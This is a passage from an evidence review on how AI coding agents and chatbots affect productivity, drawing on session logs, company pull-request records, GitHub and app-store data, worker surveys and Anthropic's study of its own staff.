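The best outside comparison is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 public software projects. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions with agents and links them to the resulting commits. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code and most of the rest from other companies' agents.

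In the Claude Code data, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They also interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than in an earlier Anthropic study. It was therefore mostly users who noticed that something had gone wrong. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote over 99% of the code, so people can leave nearly all of the typing to an agent and still decide what the code should do.

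Scientists responded to the model's work somewhat less often. Liao and colleagues found that they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Both figures leave out the checks that people do without typing anything. A developer who reads 200 lines, finds nothing wrong and moves on leaves the same record as one who never looked. Reading all of a model's output is also becoming impractical. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that it would take even the company's non-technical staff half their working week.

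Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, mostly because users chose not to keep the rest. The discarded code was not all wasted, since a developer may ask for two versions and choose one. Where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, users kept 65% of its output. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean better code or less careful checking.

There is some reason to suspect that people check code less carefully when agents write it. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, 0.15 in those by people and agents together and 0.12 in those by people alone. The projects and developers differed between these groups, so the agents may not be the whole cause. But the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within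 eight months, so any difference in security now affects much more code.

SWE-chat also used language models to label its sessions, but Baumann and colleagues tested them against human judgements. The model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and two human raters gave an average score of at least 50 to 88 of the 100 sessions they scored. These similar totals make it unlikely that the model's scores were far too high overall, but they don't prove that the model and the raters agreed about each session. Anthropic compared its own classifiers mainly with automatic records and a stronger model, because it considers many Claude Code sessions too long and complex for people to label reliably. Over 90% of the sessions that its model labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. This is good evidence for the labels on types of work, but little evidence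 for harder judgements, such as who made a decision or whether a user was an expert.

The data may be missing some failures. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of sessions went unrecorded and failed completely, the average success score would fall from 73 to 59. Their records follow the code only as far as the commit, and Anthropic's stop when the session ends, so neither set of records shows whether a reviewer later rejected a commit, whether it went into a program nobody used, or whether customers rely on it.

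## Company and code-repository data: does more output become more finished work?

After a developer commits code, colleagues have to accept the change, someone has to put it into a product, and customers have to want that product. Researchers can use company records and public code repositories to track work through these later steps, over months or years of ordinary AI use. But people mostly chose for themselves when to start using AI, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

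### A company that ordered twice as much

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and Claude Code soon became the main one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

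The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods had a slightly larger increase, so new hires don't explain the rise.

A target like this gives people a reason to inflate the count, most easily by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Developers also worked more days, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain. Agents often write longer code for the same job, so the growth in size is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems. The records can't show whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written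 code.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

He et al. used difference-in-differences, comparing each developer who started using AI with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. A developer's monthly count rose by about 12% at the start and kept rising with accumulated use, reaching 1.46 times the old level at the amount of use seen in April 2026.

The rest of the increase to 2.09 times reached all developers at once, mostly in early 2026. It may have come from AI that helped everyone, such as automatic reviewers, or from something unrelated. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company's output somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think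 these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The top quarter of developers by AI use roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be partly a result of high output, because developers with a lot to build have more reason to run an agent. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. This difference could be chance, but it fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on projects about ten years old.

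Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, spending per pull request rose from about $1.60 to $19.

### What happened to review

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests by April 2026 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough count:

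| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

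This shift had no visible effect on the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one), which fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a slower one. A design flaw that makes every later change harder may never lead anyone to undo the original change, and faults can take longer than two weeks to surface.

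Human review also slowed the work down. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers needing more time. This fits the prediction that the slowest step limits total output, though the company partly avoided the bottleneck by letting software approve some changes.

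Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the developer formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents, so part of the difference comes from who these people are and which projects they work on.

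### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measure the gain at stages beyond the pull request, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's internal usage records for more than 100,000 developers. They match each developer who adopts an AI tool with a similar developer from one year earlier. If someone first used an agent on 10 September 2025, her match opened a pull request on 10 September 2024 and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 12 weeks. By 2025, many developers were using AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same year might also have been using it.

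The main risk in these estimates is that people adopt a tool when they are about to be busy anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to products without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from a paid GitHub subscription, but a lasting rise of about 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. For AI agents that work while the developer watches, the rise was 109%. A burst of work at the time of adoption could therefore explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

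The table gives the estimated change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the three effects.

| What they counted | Code completion | Agent the developer watches | Agent that works alone | All three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
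| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× |

The 180% rise in commits adds together effects on different groups of people, since the completion users adopted in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. It is also an average of percentage changes in which every developer counts equally. Agents that work under the developer's supervision raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had made fewer than one a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%.

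With code completion, most of the gain is lost before the pull request stage. Developers changed more than three times as many lines, but they changed only 51% more files and produced only 11% more pull requests. The gain shrinks little after that. With agents, more of the gain reaches the pull request, and the large drop comes between pull requests and projects. Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that completion only helps with typing code, while agents can also prepare commits, and some can open pull requests themselves.

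They also fit an economic model to the completion data, in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next step. Under their estimates, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, and the code increase they observed already produces nearly all of that gain. They describe the model as highly stylised, and it uses only two numbers to fit the whole pattern. But it shows how a tool could triple the code and leave the number of products almost unchanged.

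Human bottlenecks may not explain all of the drop. A developer who makes three times as many changes to one project still counts as working on one project. Teams that publish on a fixed schedule might put more into each release instead of publishing more often. The release estimate also leaves out anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, which reduces the number of completion users from about 14,000 in the commit estimate to roughly 3,500. Those who remain are probably more established developers, who tend to gain less. Demirer and colleagues found the same shrinking pattern when they estimated the effects separately for developers with different levels of earlier activity, so the change in sample is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

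### More apps and no more use

App store listings show whether the extra software is released to the public. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps in Google's Play Store had been declining for years and recovered modestly. There was no increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

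Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, for the three stores where they could measure this. The totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps brought consumers neither new hits nor a better choice of niche products. The conclusion about niche products is less certain. If monthly releases of iPhone apps double from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share that gets at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that find at least a small audience still rises from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may have switched to apps that suit them better without changing total use. The data do clearly show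 that a typical new app now finds fewer users than it did before agents.

These figures come from public projects and app stores. Much of the world's software runs inside companies and appears in neither, so the figures would not include a tool's improvements to a bank's payment system.

### Documents, emails and queries

Outside software, the available records are usually further from a finished product. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used activity logs from Microsoft's office software at several large international companies. Among people who used the software's AI more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it, actions rose by 21.2% in productivity applications such as Word and by 7.1% in communication applications, relative to the comparison group. They read and organised less email, so their activity shifted towards documents and individual work.

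A recorded action shows that someone used the software, but a better way of working can produce more or fewer actions. An analyst who has a model draft a brief, deletes half, pastes in another version and fixes the formatting may generate more actions than if she had written it from start to finish, and end up with the same brief. Reading fewer emails could mean that a summary told her what she needed, or that she missed something a colleague wrote.

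The threshold of 100 uses also selects people by what they did after adoption, and a person with a heavy workload in those weeks would probably use both Word and the AI more. The comparison with other users can't fully remove this effect, so some of the 21.2% may be due to workload rather than the AI.

An earlier trial, reported in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), avoided this by giving licences for the tool to randomly chosen people among more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. To protect privacy, the researchers could not see what people wrote, so they could study how people spent their time but not whether their work improved. Average usage rates ranged from 9% at some firms to 75% at others.

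Counting AI use is riskier still, especially when a firm sets a target for it. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a company that lowered its target for employees' AI use at some branches before others. Measured use fell after the change, but work-related queries that were not repeats fell by only about 2.7 a month per employee, which could easily be chance. Much of the lost activity had apparently been repeated or off-topic questions, which a company judging its AI programme by the number of queries would have counted as progress.

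### Hours, pay and the productivity of firms

If AI made people much more productive, it might eventually affect how long they work and what they earn. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used official records to study workers who had chatbots. *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay* (Rowe, 2025) reports that they found no significant effect on either, and that users saved about 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

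That result is dated because it covers earlier chatbots, not today's agents. Hours and pay are also indirect measures of productivity. A salaried worker who saves an hour usually still works until the end of the day and spends the hour on something else. Her pay may not rise unless other employers would offer more for what she now produces.

Newer Danish data link AI adoption to lower employment. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used monthly pay records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023 and compare their employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind trend than at firms without AI. A firm on course for 50 employees would have had about 44 or 45. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but showed no sign of extra layoffs. In occupations most exposed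 to AI, employment fell 25% below its trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier result for individuals that AI affects firms, but it doesn't show that the firms became more productive. Output per person rose by about 12% if the firms produced as much as they otherwise would have, and by less or not at all if they produced less. Pay records can't show which happened. Firms that adopted in 2023 may also have been planning to stay small, although comparing each firm with its own earlier path reduces that risk. The effect on employment across the whole economy was too small to detect.

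Studies of company accounts measure productivity more directly. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the accounting researcher Mark Ma describes a study in which he and his colleagues combined five years of financial reports and announcements from American public companies with millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. They found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and a firm's productivity, but firms whose employees wrote more favourably about AI tended to be more productive.

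Ma argues that layoffs make employees resent AI, and that this resentment cancels some of the benefit. The link could also run the other way, because employees have more reason to praise AI tools at firms where they work well. Glassdoor reviewers choose to post, and those who mention AI may have unusually strong opinions. The finding about managers is easier to accept, and it suggests that a chief executive's enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether AI has improved the business, though it doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

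### Why the gains shrink

Among the possible bottlenecks, review has the best direct evidence, at least in software. He and colleagues measured the extra load on reviewers and the longer wait. The company still merged the code because it accepted less human review. Firms can therefore ease this bottleneck quickly if they accept the risk of later faults or code that nobody understands. Coordination is harder to measure. None of these records show how long a change waited for a meeting, or for someone to decide whether customers needed it.

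Some of the extra output is probably worth little, judging by the employees whose queries fell with the target and the apps with almost no users. Even useful extra work may be worth less than the work already being done, as with the engineer's extra pull requests in METR's example. The checks by He and colleagues make it unlikely that their developers were only padding the count, but none measured what the added code was worth to a customer.

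Another explanation is that firms need time to reorganise, as they did with computers between the 1970s and 1990s. At the company in He's study, output reached the target ten months after the announcement, and the company had to rebuild its review process in that time. There is less evidence that individual developers got steadily better with practice. The average gain changed little, from 1.32 times after three months of use to 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine.

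Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the earliest users of Claude Code settled during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, which suggests that better models increased output. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release. However, its method removes any improvement that reached the whole company in the same month, and by the next release only 36 developers were still working without AI, so it is weak evidence against the models' role. Better models probably explain much of the recent growth in coding output.

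Weak demand could explain why more apps did not bring more use. People have limited time for apps, and search rankings have few places near the top, so a good new app might go unnoticed. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish this from the possibility that the extra apps are worse. Both explanations could be true, since they cite other research in which new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. The Danish firms also fit the limited-demand explanation, because a firm that could sell much more would have less reason to cut hiring.

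Finally, these measures may miss some gains. A release counts once whether it fixes one fault or many, and an activity log doesn't distinguish a brief that leads a client to a better decision from one that misleads her. The measures can understate gains, because time saved on internal software may never appear in public data. They can also overstate gains, because the time colleagues later spend repairing poor AI-written code may take months to show up in any data.

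## Surveys and case reports from firms and research groups

Logs and code repositories miss work that leaves no record, such as the morning an analyst spends finding out what a client needs. Researchers can ask people about that work and how much AI helps with it. But people have to guess how the same work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about that by roughly 40 percentage points. Companies' published accounts of how their staff work with models often describe the division of work in more detail than logs do, but their writers usually have an interest in the result.

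### Speed and value in technical work

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question.

One question asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value people would have produced without it. Someone who answers "twice as long" to the first should answer "about half" to the second, but the two sets of answers were noticeably inconsistent, so respondents were probably giving rough impressions.

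METR has other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two more made claims that did not fit what METR knows about agents. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even this was better described as an increase in output than in value.

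Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, but the trial result is still a reason to treat the 1.3 estimate with caution.

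The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. Employers receive most of the value of extra work, so an employee's offer is a poor measure of that value. Some respondents also offered more than their entire estimated pay.

### A small group with most of the saved hours

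METR's respondents are far from typical workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, 20,275 of them in work, from the summer of 2026. Of the workers, 55% did not use AI for work even once a month, so the median worker saved no time with it. A third said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the reported hours saved.

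Workers with more education are much more likely to report that AI saves them time, mostly because more of them use it. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high-school graduates. AI was used at least monthly by 74% of workers with a graduate degree and 30% of high-school graduates. Among these users, the shares who said they saved at least an hour were much closer, at about 80% and 67%. The gap was similar between users with formal training from their employer (83%) and those without it (67%), though employers probably train the people whose jobs suit AI best.

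Lazer and colleagues did not measure how people used the time they saved. An earlier survey found almost no link between the hours people said they had saved and the change in their output. One possible reason is that work expands to fill the hours. Where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it.

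The respondents came from online panels. Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population on age, education and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for panel members being more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education. The estimated share of workers who use AI may therefore be too high. The finding that time savings are concentrated is probably more reliable, because people would have to misjudge their time in very different ways to produce that pattern.

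### How collaborative people think they are

Anthropic (2025) had its Claude model interview 1,250 professionals, recruited through websites for small paid jobs, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 1,000 came from a general mix of occupations, 125 did creative work and 125 were scientists. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations from that time, 47% were augmentation and 49% were automation.

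Anthropic offers several explanations. The interviewees may have differed from Claude's ordinary users, or used other companies' models for some of their work. Some may have rewritten the model's output after the chat ended, so their use would look more automated in the records than it was. Or they may have thought of their use as more collaborative than it was.

Also, one figure is a share of people and the other a share of conversations. If the analyst has three long sessions about a brief each week and makes seven quick requests to translate or reformat something, she could reasonably call AI a collaborator, since most of her time with it goes into the brief. Yet 70% of her conversations would be recorded as automation. The gap between the figures is therefore not good evidence that people misdescribe what they do.

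The interviews are more informative about control and checking. All 125 creative professionals wanted to keep control of their work, but many admitted that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions, and one artist put its share of the ideas at 60%. Concerns about trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of the interviews with scientists. One mathematician said he had saved no time once he had checked the model's output. The scientists wanted help with hypotheses but mostly used AI for writing, reviewing literature and fixing code. A later analysis of scientists' messages to ChatGPT, by Liao and colleagues in 2026, found that people exploring a new direction often asked the model what to investigate.

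### Agent hours and waiting at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied its own staff twice. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews (Anthropic, 2025). The second study (Wilmers and colleagues, October 2026) relies much less on opinion, because it combines 17 staff interviews with employment records, logs of AI use, calendars and interviewers' notes on job candidates. Anthropic tripled in size in the year before the second study and has rebuilt its work around agents, so it is an extreme case.

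By August 2026, the agents that staff directed ran for six hours for every hour the staff worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of every session that an employee started, including helper agents running at the same time, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated staff hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week.

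The company's ratio measures how much agent work people start, not how much useful work the company gets. An employee who keeps six agents running all day reaches it whether the agents build six useful features or six versions of one feature, five of which the employee throws away. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, since an agent may write a program in minutes or spend an hour on something a colleague would have known by heart.

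Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, a five-hour session would contain one hour of work by the agent and four hours of waiting. An agent that worked instantly would shorten the session to four hours, but a person who answered twice as fast would shorten it to three. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

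Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary by a writer on software and complex systems, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and often it may not. An idle employee costs as much as a busy one, but an idle agent costs very little, so an analyst loses almost nothing by letting an agent wait until after lunch. The delay matters when something else depends on the answer, but agents are bad at indicating when that is the case. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger.

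### Reading, managing and meeting

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long a person reading 250 words a minute would take to read everything her agents wrote in a week. Hochstein gives the results for several departments.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
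| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that speed, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. Much of that is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, so the figure overstates the problem. Still, an engineer in this position can't read it all and has to choose what to check. Staff have responded partly by having agents do some of the checking, such as reviewing another agent's output or sorting other agents' requests.

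This work of managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22% of employees' sessions with Claude. It includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing for them, and building tools to monitor them. A language model estimated the share from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the result as 22% of employees' time, but chat summaries don't measure time. An employee might set up several agents in a short chat and spend the rest of the day talking to colleagues.

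The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and even technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more. Wilmers and colleagues think this is because staff now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion. But the company has also tripled in size, which would probably have increased time in meetings anyway.

Some teams' work changed completely. A product design team used to write short pieces of text for Anthropic's website, including greetings to users. In spring 2026 it began having AI write them, and its members moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. These moves resemble the economists' prediction that people shift to the steps that remain after automation, though the company had plenty of new work for them.

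### Output and hiring at Anthropic

By mid-2026, engineers at Anthropic were making 5.1 times as many commits per person as in December 2025. The company's lawyers also processed more contracts, and its salespeople closed more deals. The sales figures are weak evidence that AI made anyone better at selling, because demand for Anthropic's products was rising fast over the same period.

The evidence on code is stronger because Wilmers and colleagues had a comparison group. They followed 192 engineers who took up agents and 74 who did not, and found that the first group added much more code after adopting them. Engineers counted as adopters from the first month they used agents at least five times. A busy month could explain both the agent use and the extra code, and Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that people do not adopt tools at random. They also warn that more code may not mean better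 code or more benefit to the business. Demirer and colleagues found that large increases in commits came with only small increases in releases, which supports that caution.

Wilmers and colleagues compared the quality of agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the company's software. They found no difference in how much of the code coworkers later deleted or undid. Because the comparison is within the same person, the result can't be explained by better engineers being the ones who use agents. But engineers may give agents the easier changes and write the difficult ones themselves, in which case equal results would make the agents look better than they are.

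The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The junior shares hardly changed in the non-technical departments. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) adds that roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five in software engineering said they had cut back on hiring because of AI.

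These are shares of a fast-growing company, so the number of junior staff still rose. Technical staff fell from 61% of employees to 56%. If the company had started with 100 employees, about 13 would have been junior technical staff. After it tripled in size, about 24 of 300 would have been, nearly twice as many. But Anthropic hired fewer juniors than it would have with the old mix, and its managers attribute that partly to AI.

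According to Wilmers and colleagues, hiring managers now value judgement and independent work more, and technical knowledge less. Hochstein thinks the company has found that agents can do the well-defined tasks it used to give junior engineers, but can't yet replace a senior engineer's judgement. He worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Anthropic concedes that none of its measures to protect staff, such as share ownership and transfers to other teams, addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

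### A vendor as its own case study

According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the October study. Anthropic sells the agents the study describes, and the newspaper reported that the company might list on the stock market within weeks. Axios had noted in connection with an earlier Anthropic study that the company wants users and investors to see its technology as revolutionary. Wilmers and colleagues published totals and charts but not the underlying data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

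How much interpretation a figure needs is a better guide to its reliability in such a study than whether it looks like bad news for the company. Even the bad news here flatters the product, because agents that take over junior engineers' work must be good at it. The company's records should show quite reliably whom it hired and how long people spent in meetings. Attributing changes in hiring and meeting time to AI requires much more interpretation, because the company tripled in size while its product sold extremely well.

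The study is still useful evidence of how work can be organised around agents, because few other companies have gone as far or have such detailed records. A bank or consultancy could learn from it which problems to expect, such as unread output and interruptions from agents, but would learn much less about the size of its own gains.

### Companies that reorganised their work

In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) adds that the researchers held 66 interviews at American companies ranging from new AI firms to law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies, and found that contractors, particularly those abroad, were the first to lose work.

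Reorganising work could matter more than the tool itself. Suppose four analysts each take eight hours to write a brief, and a fifth takes two hours to check one. In a 40-hour week, the four can write 20 briefs and the fifth can check all 20. If a model cuts writing time to two hours, the four can write 80, but the firm still delivers 20 because the fifth can't check any more. If one writer moves to checking, three people can write 60 briefs and two can check 40, so the firm delivers 40. The gain would be smaller if drafts from a model took longer to check.

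Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, quotes a description of one such approach as moving people "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". When a better model can do some of those tasks, the company will have to reorganise again. Cawley also reports Anthropic's finding that workers can feel watched when their leaders push them to use AI.

The researchers chose the companies for their variety, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so a firm that gave up on Claude after a failed reorganisation would not have been included. Nobody compared the companies that reorganised with similar ones that did not. The claim about hiring has better support. Danish pay records, which don't come from an AI company, also showed firms with AI hiring less without laying off more people.

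In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 large employers in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They included projects that stalled as well as ones that grew, which makes their comparison more useful than a collection of successes. Google and the Siegel Family Endowment paid for the research, but Armstrong and Shah were not reporting on a product of their own.

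They found companies using generative AI on three kinds of problem:

| Problem | What slows people down | What the model does | What it might mean for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bottleneck" | Many small, nearly routine tasks take time from more valuable work | Does those tasks faster | It copies figures from filings into a table |
| "Cafeteria" | People need the views of experts in several fields and have to combine them | Predicts what the experts would say from their earlier work | It drafts what the tax department would probably object to |
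| "Learning curve" | A newcomer needs a long time for a complex task | Helps the newcomer work as if more experienced | It explains how insurers report their reserves |

Experiments provide stronger evidence for the last two uses than the interviews can. At Procter & Gamble, a model gave individuals some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. At BCG, ChatGPT helped consultants do data science they could not have done alone.

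Across the companies, people moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for instance, stopped talking to customers and began overseeing a chatbot that did. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists who once operated a mill by hand and later watched it follow a computer program. Programmers seem to have made a similar move, since in Anthropic's records of Claude Code people made most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions.

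Supervising automated systems can be a good job or a bad one. Nuclear plant operators generally have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch automated factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect the same range with generative AI, with some tools leaving people to read routine output all day and others requiring them to interpret results and find out what went wrong. They think employers have a good deal of choice about which kind of job they create.

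The projects that had grown beyond a trial tended to address a problem the company had been trying to solve before generative AI, combine generative AI with other technology, and have the support of experts who worked close to the process. These projects may also have had more money and attention from the start, so copying these features would not guarantee success. When employees found their own uses for AI, the benefits varied so much that companies struggled to measure them. Armstrong and Shah found that some tools reduced the skill that work requires, while others needed as much expertise as before, or more.

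## What happens to the human contribution when the model improves

When a firm replaces its model with a better one, the analyst who uses it may get more done, or she may just have less to add. Most experiments can't show which, because all the participants who get a model get the same one. A few studies vary the model, and in those a better model did not reliably lead to better work from the people using it.

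### Thirteen models and nearly the same grade

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with no model or with one of thirteen, ranging from small early models to the strongest of the time. Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a report on a company's expansion, interpreting a statistical test or comparing suppliers' contracts. A task took 26 minutes on average. People with more than five years' experience in the field graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

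People with a model scored 3.91 on average, compared with 3.32 for people without one, and earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished sooner. Newer models seemed to save more time, with each year of progress in the models associated with 8% less time per task, or about two minutes on a task that takes 25 minutes without a model.

That yearly figure may not reflect steady improvement in the models. Merali dates the group without a model to November 2022, month zero of the timeline, so the trend apparently includes the step from having no model to having any model. In base pay, a month of progress is worth 1.9 cents a minute and having any model is worth 56 cents a minute, the same as 29 months of progress. A jump on first getting a model, with little improvement afterwards, could produce a similar trend. When Merali compared models by the computing used to train them, a tenfold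 increase went with 6% less time, but that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31). Merali extends the 8% trend to project a 20% rise in American productivity over ten years. Without the trend, the same formula gives about 9%.

The results on quality are more striking, but they cover only the analytical tasks, which a person could finish in text. The other tasks needed several steps in software that the chat window couldn't operate, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

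| Who did the analytical tasks | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Person with a weaker model | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to just over 6 |
| Person with one of the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People using the weaker models did better than either the people or the models alone, which is synergy. People using the strongest models still did better than people without a model, but far worse than those models alone. Models trained with more computing power earned steadily higher grades on their own, while people using a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had.

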